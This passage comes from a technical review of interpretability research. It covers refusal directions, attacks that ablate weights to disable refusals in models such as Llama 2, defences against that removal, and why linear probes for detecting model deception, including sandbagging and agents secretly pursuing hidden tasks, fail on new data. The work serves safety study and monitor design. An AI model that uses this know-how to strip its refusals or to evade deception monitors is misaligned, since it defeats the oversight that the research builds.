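Removing the whole direction destroys most of the ordinary output. The narrower edit preserves its main component and still removes what distinguishes refusals.

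Real models behaved similarly. When Wei and colleagues removed the single most important safety component from each matrix of the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on six general tasks fell from 58% to 38%. But they could disable most refusals by removing only perpendicular parts, using fewer than 100 of the 4,096 components. In one case, the model failed to refuse 71% of harmful requests under normal use, while its accuracy stayed at 58%. They counted any answer without typical refusal phrases as a failure to refuse, which can overstate how many answers were harmful. A similar analysis of individual weights found that about 3% were critical to safety but not to general ability.

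These results show that refusal in Llama 2 depends on a small part of the weights that matters little for ordinary tasks. They don't show that this part contains everything the model uses to refuse. The 38% accuracy suggests that the most important safety directions also contribute a lot to ordinary tasks.

### Safety updates and ordinary learning

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for safety in the changes that training makes. They subtracted the weights of a base model from those of its safety-aligned version and took the leading singular vectors of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. They also built a version from models fine-tuned only on safe answers. They ran four tests on five Llama and Qwen models:

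1. They trained models on mathematics or on harmful answers, and measured how much of each update lay in the subspace. The shares were about the same. Keeping only the part in the leading directions preserved more of both effects than keeping an equally large part in random directions.
2. They trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update in the subspace. Mathematical ability and harmfulness fell together.
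3. They compared the leading directions of different updates. In the aligned models, the harmful and mathematical updates overlapped most. In the models trained only on safe answers, the safety and mathematical updates did.
4. They compared activations on harmful and mathematical prompts. Two sets of harmful prompts didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematical ones.

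For the third and fourth tests, they measured the overlap between two subspaces with

$$\frac{\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

where the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspaces, $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of dimensions, and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of squared entries. The result is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other.

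The training tests are good evidence against using these particular subspaces as safety filters. The activation test is weaker evidence, because two groups can share their leading directions and still be easy to separate. Suppose harmful prompts produce the activations $(10, 1)$ and $(-10, 1)$, while harmless ones produce $(10, -1)$ and $(-10, -1)$. The first coordinate accounts for 99% of the squared size in both groups, so they have the same leading direction, but the sign of the second coordinate separates them perfectly. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety alignment "is not linearly separable in LLMs", which is too strong a claim for overlap between leading directions to support. Probes and refusal directions often separate harmful from harmless prompts.

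The results of Ponkshe and colleagues are compatible with those of Wei and colleagues. Both groups found that the most influential directions serve safety and general ability together. Wei and colleagues then subtracted the shared part and found a small remainder that refusal needs. Ponkshe and colleagues didn't make that subtraction, and they studied where further training changes the weights, not which existing weights refusal depends on. A small component can be necessary for refusal even if harmful training changes many other weights. Nobody has run both sets of tests on the same subspaces.

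### Making refusal harder to remove

If a model is easy to make unsafe because its refusals rely on one direction, training might make them rely on more directions. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trained models to give longer refusals, consisting of a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical reason. The table shows how these models performed before and after researchers ablated a refusal direction. MMLU tests general knowledge.

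| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 92.7% | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 100% | 90.9% | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 96.7% | 59.6 | 54.4 |

The fall in MMLU comes from the ablation, so it is a cost to whoever attacks the model and not to ordinary users.

Varying only the opening words of refusals may also make refusal harder to remove. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* found that more varied openings raised the stable rank of the resulting changes in activations. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so singular values of 10, 5 and 5 give a stable rank of 1.5. Ablating one direction then tended to reduce refusals less, though according to the study, varied refusals alone are unlikely to be a complete defence.

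Another approach, used in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), is to ablate a refusal direction during training so that the model learns to refuse without it. The researchers tried recalculating the direction as the model changed, but the result was unstable, so they used a fixed one. A model trained this way could still depend on a different direction that someone finds later.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tried to make the direction harder to find by training a low-rank adapter to make harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the difference-in-means direction. The training reduces half the square of $d'$, the measure of separation that Braun used to predict steering. It also rewards the model for repeating its original refusals and its original answers to harmless prompts, so that it doesn't just forget what a harmful request is.

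Brugere and colleagues compared seven defences on eight models, using four methods that edit the weights and one that supplies the start of a compliant answer. They scored harm from 0 to 1 and checked whether the models still gave useful answers. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Defence | Harm after ablating a direction | Harm under the most effective attack | Answers that address the question | MMLU |
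|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 98.7% | 78.2% |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 99.5% | 78.3% |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 96.6% | 77.7% |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 98.8% | 78.2% |
| AMRA | 0.04 | 0.12 | 52.7% | 66.3% |

ART and ReFAT train models to keep refusing after a direction is removed, while AMRA disguises the activations that carry it. AMRA had the lowest harm scores, but only because models using it often failed to give a sensible answer to any prompt. On a combined score for safety and usefulness, every defence except INSEP did worse than having no defence on at least one of the eight models.

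INSEP's lead is probably smaller than it appears in the main comparison, because INSEP was trained against compliant openings, one of the five attacks, and the other defences ran with their published settings. When Brugere and colleagues tuned those settings, the best competitor's combined score on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.46 to 0.76, compared with 0.86 for INSEP without that tuning.

They also didn't test attackers who fine-tune the defended model or optimise a new direction on it. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), which proposes adding a false signal to mislead attackers, reports that repeatedly re-estimating the direction remained a challenge for every defence it evaluated. This defence also made some models refuse more harmless requests. Current methods can make one kind of removal much harder, but there is little evidence that they make refusal hard to remove in general.

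### Protecting a fixed subspace

Other defences try to preserve safety during legitimate fine-tuning. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) freezes the weight components that respond most to harmful prompts and trains only the smallest ones. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) calculates a safety subspace from the activations of a guard model (a model that screens prompts and answers) and keeps it fixed during training. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) describes a more flexible method, SafeAnchor, which updates its subspace after each new task and retrains the model on safety examples when safety declines.

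Freezing the weights most important to safety may not be enough to preserve a model's refusals during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues froze these weights in Llama 2 7B and fine-tuned it on ordinary, harmless instructions. After 10 training examples, freezing two-thirds of the weights reduced the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse from 53% to 23%. After 100 examples, freezing reduced it only from 94% to 89%. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning had created new pathways that bypass the frozen weights.

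Suppose a model refuses when the first number in its activation is above 0.5, and a protected matrix writes a 1 there for harmful requests. If an unprotected matrix learns to write −1 there too, the sum is 0 and the model stops refusing, although no protected weight has changed. Blocking every trainable matrix from writing to the first number might not prevent this. If an existing later layer subtracts the second number from the first, a trainable matrix can learn to write a 1 to the second number, which also brings the first number to 0.

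Nadaf's experiments show how much this difference between weights and activations can matter. Nadaf found a "persona" subspace by having Qwen2.5-14B process identical answers after prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or careful. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace reduced it only to 27.5%. But blocking weight updates from writing to the persona subspace barely changed the rate, which was 26.6% with the block and 26.7% without it.

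The successful intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and its score for giving bad advice in the training domain fell from 0.90 to zero. That would be welcome if the task were only to give bad advice, but it leaves open whether the method can preserve a useful skill learned from the same data. Subtracting the persona component from the weights after training didn't reliably reduce misalignment. The component made up only 0.3% of the size of the total weight change.

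Steering a model away from a harmful direction during training can make it more misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the persona direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%, a result that held across three random seeds. Steering by the same amount in random directions didn't increase it. The training may have compensated for the steering, leaving the model more misaligned once the steering stopped.

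Given these results, a developer can't assume that a model is safe because its protected subspace hasn't changed. A better test is to compare the model's behaviour after fine-tuning with that of a model fine-tuned while protecting a random subspace of the same size. This would show whether the chosen directions matter or whether any restriction on learning would have the same effect. The test should also measure how well the model learned the new skill, since a defence can appear to preserve safety by preventing the model from learning much.

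Changing the training data can sometimes avoid this trade-off. Drake and Eberstadt tried inoculation, which adds to the training prompts an instruction that makes the bad behaviour expected. Misalignment after training on insecure code fell from 4.75% to zero, and the share of coherent code rose from 65% to 87%. The method doesn't require finding a safety subspace, but they tested it only in Qwen2.5.

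## Why linear probes fail on new kinds of data

A developer who wants a linear probe to detect lies usually has to train it on staged lies and hope that it recognises other kinds. Such a probe can be almost perfect on held-out examples from its own dataset and close to chance on a different one. There are three possible explanations:

- The activations on the new data don't contain the information.
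- The activations contain it along a direction, but the probe learned a different direction.
- The activations contain it only in a nonlinear form.

### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers can test these explanations by training new probes on labelled examples of the new data and scoring them on held-out examples.

| Explanation | New linear probe | New nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Information absent | Fails | Fails |
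| Original probe learned another direction | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Nonlinear form only | Fails | Succeeds |

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) ran most of this test on four kinds of lie in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Linear probes trained on other data averaged an AUROC of 0.47, and more flexible quadratic probes did no better, at 0.42. A third probe, which was applied to the activations after the follow-up question "Was your last response deceptive?", scored 0.41. But linear probes trained on those follow-up activations within each dataset averaged 0.93, so the information was linearly available and the original follow-up probe had learned the wrong direction.

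In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), linear probes trained to detect spontaneous deception from the last token of the prompt had an accuracy of only 54–58%, even on data of the same kind as their training data. On the response, accuracy was 91–93%. Perhaps the information is missing at the end of the prompt because the model doesn't represent that it will deceive until it starts to answer, although a nonlinear representation would also fit the result.

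It is hard to show that a model lacks some information, because a nonlinear probe can fail for lack of training data. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), linear probes trained on 300 examples detected bias in 69 of 72 settings, while two kinds of nonlinear probe detected it in only 46 and 53. Nonlinear probes can also mislead when they succeed. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), one seemed to recover the colours of objects from six models, but it did at least as well on a control task designed to detect probes that learn the labels themselves instead of reading them from the model.

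Even when a new linear probe succeeds, the information it recovers may be only a small part of the representation. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) reports that linear probes could recover two hidden coordinates almost perfectly from an untrained network, because a large enough set of random features contains nearly everything in some linear combination. Those coordinates accounted for only about a fifth of the variance in the network's features. A probe's success is still enough to reject the other two explanations, because it shows that the information is linearly recoverable.

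### From role-play to insider trading

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked more closely at how a probe picks the wrong direction. (OOD means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) They trained a probe on 231 responses from Llama 3.1 8B in role-play scenarios that gave it a chance to lie, averaging the layer-15 activations over each response. They then tested the probe on three other datasets:

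- In Insider Trading Confirm, a model acting as a trader has hidden its use of inside information and must say whether it used any. The AUROC was 0.874.
- In Insider Trading Report, the trader decides whether to admit using inside information in the first place. The AUROC was 0.706.
- In Sandbagging, instructions tell the model to do badly on some tasks on purpose. The AUROC was 0.606.

To test whether the information was missing, Yoo and Skapars trained linear probes on each new dataset using only the 100 leading principal components of the role-play activations. These probes scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the components contained the information in linear form, and the role-play probe had weighted them badly.

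A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first number in an activation tracks deception and the second tracks flat denials. In the role-play data, liars deny things, so lies produce (1, 2) and honest answers produce (0, 0). A probe that uses the difference in means, (1, 2), as its direction gives lies a reading of 5 and honest answers a reading of 0. In a new dataset, the honest answers contain the denials, so lies produce (1, 0) and honest answers produce (0, 2). The probe now gives lies a reading of 1 and honest answers a reading of 4, which is the wrong order. A probe trained on the same role-play data without the second number works on the new dataset, giving lies a reading of 1 and honest answers a reading of 0.

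Yoo and Skapars searched for components to keep as follows:

1. Start with no components.
2. Try adding each of the 100 in turn. Each time, train a probe on the role-play data using only the chosen components, and measure its AUROC on the new dataset.
3. Keep the component that helps most, and repeat until none improves AUROC by more than 0.001.

The search kept an average of 8 components for Insider Trading Confirm, 15 for Insider Trading Report and 14 for Sandbagging. The table gives the results for the two harder datasets.

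| Probe | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play data, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play data, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play data, components chosen by the search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| New dataset, 100 components | 0.94–0.95 | 0.869 |

The search needs labelled examples of the deception it is meant to detect, so it isn't a usable method for new kinds. The probe's weights come only from role-play data, but the labels from the new dataset determine which components it can use. Yoo and Skapars tested each selection on examples that the search hadn't seen, and treat the scores as an upper bound on what a method without those labels could achieve. The bound is approximate, because adding one component at a time can miss a better combination.

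The search can also choose from about $4 \times 10^{16}$ possible sets of 14 components out of 100. Even if role-play lies and sandbagging had nothing in common, about half of a role-play probe's weights would have the right sign for sandbagging by chance, and the search could pick those components. Repeating the search with shuffled role-play labels would show how much of the improvement comes from having so many sets to choose from.

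Simpler rules for choosing components did worse. Keeping the highest-variance components matched the search only on Insider Trading Confirm. Keeping those the role-play probe weighted most heavily did no better than using the full activations. Keeping those that mattered most to a probe trained on the new dataset worked well for Insider Trading Report but scored below chance on Sandbagging. Some components that separate honest from deceptive answers in Sandbagging apparently do so in the opposite direction in role-play.

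### Choosing components by their meaning

Yoo and Skapars also tried to choose components without any labels from the new datasets. For each of the 100 components, they gave a language model the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The language model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, so the researchers kept the 19 that scored 6 in both runs.

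A probe restricted to these 19 components scored 0.881 on Insider Trading Report, compared with 0.706 for the original probe and 0.929 for the search, so it closed 78% of the gap between them. On Sandbagging it closed 25%. It did better on both datasets than a probe using the 19 components with the most variance. The 19 components were chosen without labels from the new datasets, so this result is better evidence than the search that role-play lies share something with the other kinds.

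Judging by their descriptions, some of the components the search picked look like sensible choices. Two that it picked for both of the harder datasets contrast denying or deflecting with giving details, and the language model rated each of them 6. Another that it picked for both mainly separates words about illness and leave from words about projects. The language model rated it 3, and the search had enough freedom that it may have picked this one by chance. All these results come from one model and one training dataset, and nobody has yet ablated the components to check what they do.

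### One probe or many

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, changed the training prompts instead of the components. They trained each probe on pairs in which Gemma 2 9B processed the same factual statement, once after an instruction to be honest and once after one to be deceptive. They left out the statement's last five tokens so that the probe had to rely on the effect of the instruction rather than on whether the statement turned out to be true.

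Researchers wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, along with many rewordings of a general instruction. On ten test datasets, the standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples, raised this average by 0.032. Using the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108, to 0.797. The largest gain came on questions that put the model under pressure to lie, where a probe trained on dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

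The gain of 0.108 is inflated because Natarajan and colleagues chose each dataset's best probe after seeing the scores. When they split each dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Knowing the type of deception in advance helps, but not reliably. When they generated a dataset for each type, the matching probe ranked in the top three on 8 of the 16 datasets, compared with 3 expected by chance, and beat the standard probe on 12.

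Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of factual statements. In Llama 3.3 70B, prompts explained 71.0%. These shares depend on the options the researchers tried. The prompts varied widely, but the researchers tested only three layers in Gemma, and all the training statements were simple facts. The result doesn't show that training data matters little in general, since the prompts are also part of the training data.

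Linear probes trained on the test datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so most of the shortfall, even for the matched probes, comes from learning the wrong direction. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should decide which kinds of deception concern them and build a probe for each, rather than look for a universal detector.

However, a single direction can work for several datasets even when probes trained on one transfer poorly to the others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on several kinds of truth and lying in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes for factual, logical and fictional truth transferred well to one another but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A single linear probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them.

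A broadly trained probe may combine several narrow directions. If lies shift the first number in the activation vector in one dataset and the second number in another, the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) detects both, although the two kinds of lie share no direction. It would still miss a third kind that shifts only the third number. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even a broadly trained probe.

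*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from low cosine similarities between probes, arguing that models represent truth separately for each task. Ying and colleagues reply that ordinary cosines are misleading when activations vary much more along some directions than others. For probes $a$ and $b$ they use

$$\frac{a^\top \Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma\, b}}$$

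where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8. But if the activations have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, with no correlation between the two, the probes' scores have a correlation of 0.83. This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosines. Since it requires a probe trained on the new data, it can explain a failure but can't warn of one in advance.

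### Two properties that always coincide

A probe can learn the wrong direction when its training data doesn't distinguish between two properties. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this with a game in which a model knows a secret bit and is supposed to tell the truth about it to an ally and lie about it to a rival.

| Speaker | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
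| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the last two columns are identical. A "truth probe" and an "answer probe" trained only on these trials receive the same labels, so they are the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials, the two labels are always opposite, so switching labels swaps the two groups that AUROC compares. A probe with an AUROC of 0.2 for truth on rival trials must therefore have an AUROC of 0.8 for the answer.

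Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, probes trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, over three training runs. An AUROC of 0.006 means that the probes ranked the trials almost perfectly in reverse, so the activations still contained information about the truth. Without that information, the AUROC would be about 0.5. Probes trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations.

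The perfect score is also evidence against a nonlinear explanation. The secret bit is 1 when either the speaker is a rival or the answer is 1, but not both. As with the colour of an Othello disc, a linear readout of those two facts alone can't recover the bit, so the activations must also contain it in some more direct form.

That form might only be copied from the prompt, which states the bit. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Probes trained on both kinds of speaker could read a stated bit by layer 4, but in the harder version they stayed at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000. This makes copying an unlikely explanation in the harder version, although no model deceived reliably there. The mixed probes in the main experiment had about twice as much training data as the ally-only ones, so Jayabahu can't say how much of their advantage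 comes from separating the labels.

A probe made ambiguous by aliasing can still be right. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Jayabahu also gave Llama 3.1 8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and retrained an ally-only probe for each wording. Scores ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A probe trained under one wording and left unchanged scored at least 0.875 under all the others. For one wording, the retrained and unchanged probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged probe scored 0.986. A developer who retrains a probe on honest examples for each new prompt could mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model.

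Ordinary lie-detection datasets have similar overlaps, because true answers also tend to follow instructions, be likely responses, and match the beliefs of any character the model is playing. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces three tests, each of which puts truth in conflict with one of these properties. In one, the model must add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. All eight earlier probes failed at least one test. A new probe, trained on simple facts that included answers conflicting with instructions, passed all three. It was also linear, so training data explains the older probes' failures on these tests better than linearity does.

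A property that never varies in the training data can still make a probe fail on new data. *Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses an observation by Marks that linear probes can often detect whether exactly one of two facts is true. Suppose a model represents each statement with two numbers. The first is 1 if the statement is a lie and −1 if it is honest. The second is 1 if exactly one of "lie" and "fiction" applies, and −1 otherwise. Without fiction in the training data, lies are (1, 1) and honest statements are (−1, −1), so the probe learns the direction (1, 1). In fiction, lies become (1, −1) and honest statements become (−1, 1), so the probe outputs 0 for both and can't distinguish them.

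If the model stores the second number at a quarter of the strength, the probe learns (1, 0.25). Lies in fiction then score 0.94 and honest statements score −0.94, and the probe still works. In the toy model in *Compressed Computation*, reading such combinations takes larger weights than reading the plain facts, so probes trained with a penalty on large weights tend to rely on the plain facts. This may be one reason probes transfer as well as they do.

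### Directions that flip during a conversation

More varied training data doesn't always fix a probe. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from false answers. After a prompt declaring "opposite day" and two examples, the probe classified false answers as factual and factual ones as false. They then added opposite-day examples to the training data, which should stop a probe from just tracking the answer the model is expected to give.

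The improved probe still failed on replayed conversations in which the model appeared to discuss its own consciousness or the spiritual power of chakras. Its readings stayed roughly correct for basic science questions but reversed for questions about the conversation's topic. The model's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to 0% in the chakra conversation, so the probe may have followed whatever was true for the role the model was playing. Science-fiction stories, where the pretence was explicit, had much less effect.

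These reversals are evidence against the assumption that a direction keeps its meaning in every context, but not yet against linearity. Jayabahu found an equally complete reversal in activations where another direction recovered the truth perfectly. New linear probes also succeeded on the datasets from Yoo and Skapars and from Natarajan and colleagues, so the failures there don't yet count against linearity either. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found the same pattern for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct.

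To make a case against linearity, researchers would need a concept that linear probes fail to recover even after training on varied examples of the new data, while a nonlinear probe succeeds and passes a control task. A concept could also be linear within each dataset but not across them. Separate linear probes would then work, but a single probe trained on all the data would fail. Lampinen and colleagues' role-play conversations would be good data for testing this. Researchers could train linear and nonlinear probes on questions about the topics of many conversations, then test both on conversations about new topics.

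## Whether more expressive probes do better

Developers can make a probe more expressive by letting it compute a nonlinear function of one activation, or by letting it read activations from more tokens and layers. Either change might fix a probe that has learned the wrong direction. But a more flexible probe can also fit more patterns that hold only in its training data.

### What each design adds

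To score a whole text, the simplest linear probe averages its readings over all the tokens.

A small neural network (an MLP probe) can draw a boundary that isn't flat. If a model stores the days of the week on a circle, a straight line can cut off only days that are next to one another, so no linear probe can pick out "Monday or Thursday". An MLP probe can, using one hidden unit that responds to Monday and another that responds to Thursday. It can also detect when exactly one of two facts is true.

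An attention probe learns which tokens to read. With a query vector $q$ and a value vector $v$, its score for a text with activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{q \cdot x_j}\,(v \cdot x_j)}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot x_j}}$$

The probe's output is a weighted average of linear readings, in which tokens with a high $q \cdot x_j$ get more weight. The probe is nonlinear only in how it computes the weights.

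Covariance probes look for features that occur together on the same token. Suppose the first number in an activation marks a claim about the model's own actions, and the second marks a false statement. A text with activations (1, 1) and (0, 0) contains a false claim about the model's actions. One with (1, 0) and (0, 1) contains a true claim about its actions and a falsehood about something else. Both average to (0.5, 0.5), so a linear probe on the average can't tell them apart. The average *product* of the two numbers is 0.5 in the first text and 0 in the second. Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* computes many such products at once:

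$$M = \frac{1}{T}(XL)^\top (XR)$$

Here $X$ has one row for each of the $T$ tokens, and the learned matrices $L$ and $R$ reduce each activation to a few numbers, which keeps $M$ small. Goodfire developed the method for models of DNA, where it predicted several kinds of genomic signal better than averaging did.

The most flexible probe is a small transformer trained on the large model's activations. It can learn how to combine information across tokens and layers.

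### Finding one request in a million tokens

How a probe combines tokens can matter more than what it computes on each one. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Nearly all the training prompts were short, but some test prompts had a request hidden in about 900,000 tokens of code.

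Averaging fails on such prompts because it dilutes the signal. Suppose one token has a reading of 10 and all the others have 0. The average is 0.1 over 100 tokens and 0.00001 over a million. Attention has the same problem, but only on longer prompts. If $q \cdot x_j$ is 5 on the important token and 0 elsewhere, that token gets 60% of the weight among 100 tokens but 0.015% among a million.

Taking the probe's highest reading across tokens avoids dilution, but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless prompt of 100 tokens sets off the probe 0.01% of the time, while a harmless prompt of one million tokens sets it off 63% of the time.

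Kramár and colleagues' results follow this pattern. Their preferred design, the rolling attention probe, computes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and takes the highest one. The last column shows misses on attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
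|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Highest single token (MultiMax) | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

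The first two rows use the same kind of linear probe, trained in the same way. Replacing the average with the highest value of a moving average found nearly all the long attacks, so the information was already linearly readable. However, this change also produced many false alarms, including on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

Rolling attention, trained without any long prompts, detected almost as many long attacks with far fewer false alarms. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. An automated search through about 2,500 designs also arrived at probes that take a maximum over tokens.

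Kramár and colleagues' results may understate how well linear probes can do. On a set of public datasets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of about 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression, which is also linear, had scored about 0.95 in earlier work. They suspect that their training settings suited larger probes. Attention probes reached about 0.98 on the same datasets, so most of their lead over the linear probe came from the linear probe's poor training.

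Better designs didn't solve the other kinds of distribution shift. Rolling attention still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of disguised attacks. The training set had only 41 multi-turn attacks, so more data might help there. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the defence. The prompted language model missed fewer multi-turn and disguised attacks, but it costs over 10,000 times as much to run as a probe. Using it only for the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain gave a lower overall error than either alone, though the error bars were wide.

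### Four designs on one large dataset

Many earlier studies trained lie-detection probes on a few hundred or a few thousand examples, perhaps too few for an expressive probe to learn anything general. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that the model has reason to believe is false. In most families, a true or false answer is followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the model's reply may also be true or false. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

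They trained four designs on activations from the same six layers:

- The linear ensemble has a separate linear probe for each layer, reads only the last token, and averages the six results.
- The MLP ensemble does the same with small neural networks.
- The covariance probe joins the six layers together and reads every token of the final question and answer.
- The axial probe is a small transformer that reads the same tokens and layers as the covariance probe.

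The main test used agents with secret instructions to pursue a second task alongside the user's. The probes had to identify the steps an agent took after it began the secret task. On the larger models, the four probe designs usually had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another, except on Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model. The table gives each probe's AUROC on Kimi K3 and the share of steps after the secret task began that it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

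| Probe | Parameters (Kimi K3) | AUROC, Kimi K3 | Caught, Kimi K3 | Caught, Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | 43,014 | 0.89 | 16.4% | 45.6% |
| MLP ensemble | 11.0 million | 0.94 | 30.5% | 39.2% |
| Covariance | 5.5 million | 0.98 | 64.5% | 29.1% |
| Axial | 8.1 million | 0.98 | 61.2% | 29.9% |

On Nemotron-3 Ultra, another very large model, the order is reversed, and the simplest probe caught the most steps. Yet on held-out examples from the training families, the covariance and axial probes had AUROCs of about 0.998, while the single-layer linear probes averaged 0.969. Nearly perfect scores on familiar data didn't predict which design would work best on agents. Probes with similar AUROCs can also perform very differently at the strict thresholds a developer would use. On the largest Qwen3.5 model, the covariance probe caught 73% of the steps and the axial probe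 50%, though both used the same activations.

Adding training data improved probes more consistently than making their design more complicated. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes for the three largest models on between 3,000 and 152,980 examples, drawn equally from all 28 families. Performance on the agent tasks was still improving at the largest dataset size. This suggests that part of the poor transfer in earlier work came from small datasets, although it doesn't separate the effect of more examples from that of more varied ones.

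### A nonlinear code or a wider view

In the Kimi K3 results, the two best designs read more tokens than the linear ensemble and combine the layers before making a decision. If evidence of a lie is spread over several tokens, or if one layer's reading can be interpreted only alongside another's, these designs will do better even when every piece of information lies along a direction. Their better results therefore don't establish that the model represents deception nonlinearly.

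The number of parameters doesn't explain the covariance probe's lead, since the MLP ensemble has twice as many and did worse. Comparing the MLP ensemble with the linear ensemble is a fairer test of nonlinearity because both read the same activations. The MLP's AUROC was 0.05 higher on Kimi K3, but it caught fewer steps than the linear ensemble on Nemotron-3 Ultra. The Kimi K3 difference is also hard to interpret because the researchers chose the training settings on a Qwen model. Other settings raised the MLP's average AUROC on held-out Kimi K3 data from 0.917 to 0.946.

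There is no comparison with a linear probe that reads the same activations as the covariance probe. Of the 320 features that feed the covariance probe's final score, 64 are linear readings averaged over tokens, apart from a step that rescales each activation. Training a probe on those 64 alone would show how much of the covariance probe's lead comes from reading more activations and how much comes from the products of features. The gap on Kimi K3 is large enough to make this test informative.

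Results from attention probes are ambiguous in the same way. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), an attention probe predicted a model's final answer from its reasoning with 88% accuracy, compared with 32% for a linear probe. An attention probe reads each token linearly, so the gap may just mean that the answer is easy to read at some tokens and absent from others. As a control, the researchers trained the same attention probe on random labels, and it failed to predict the model's answers. They conclude that the successful probe reads out information rather than working out the answer itself. The control can't establish that, because a probe trained on random labels would fail even if it could solve the problems.

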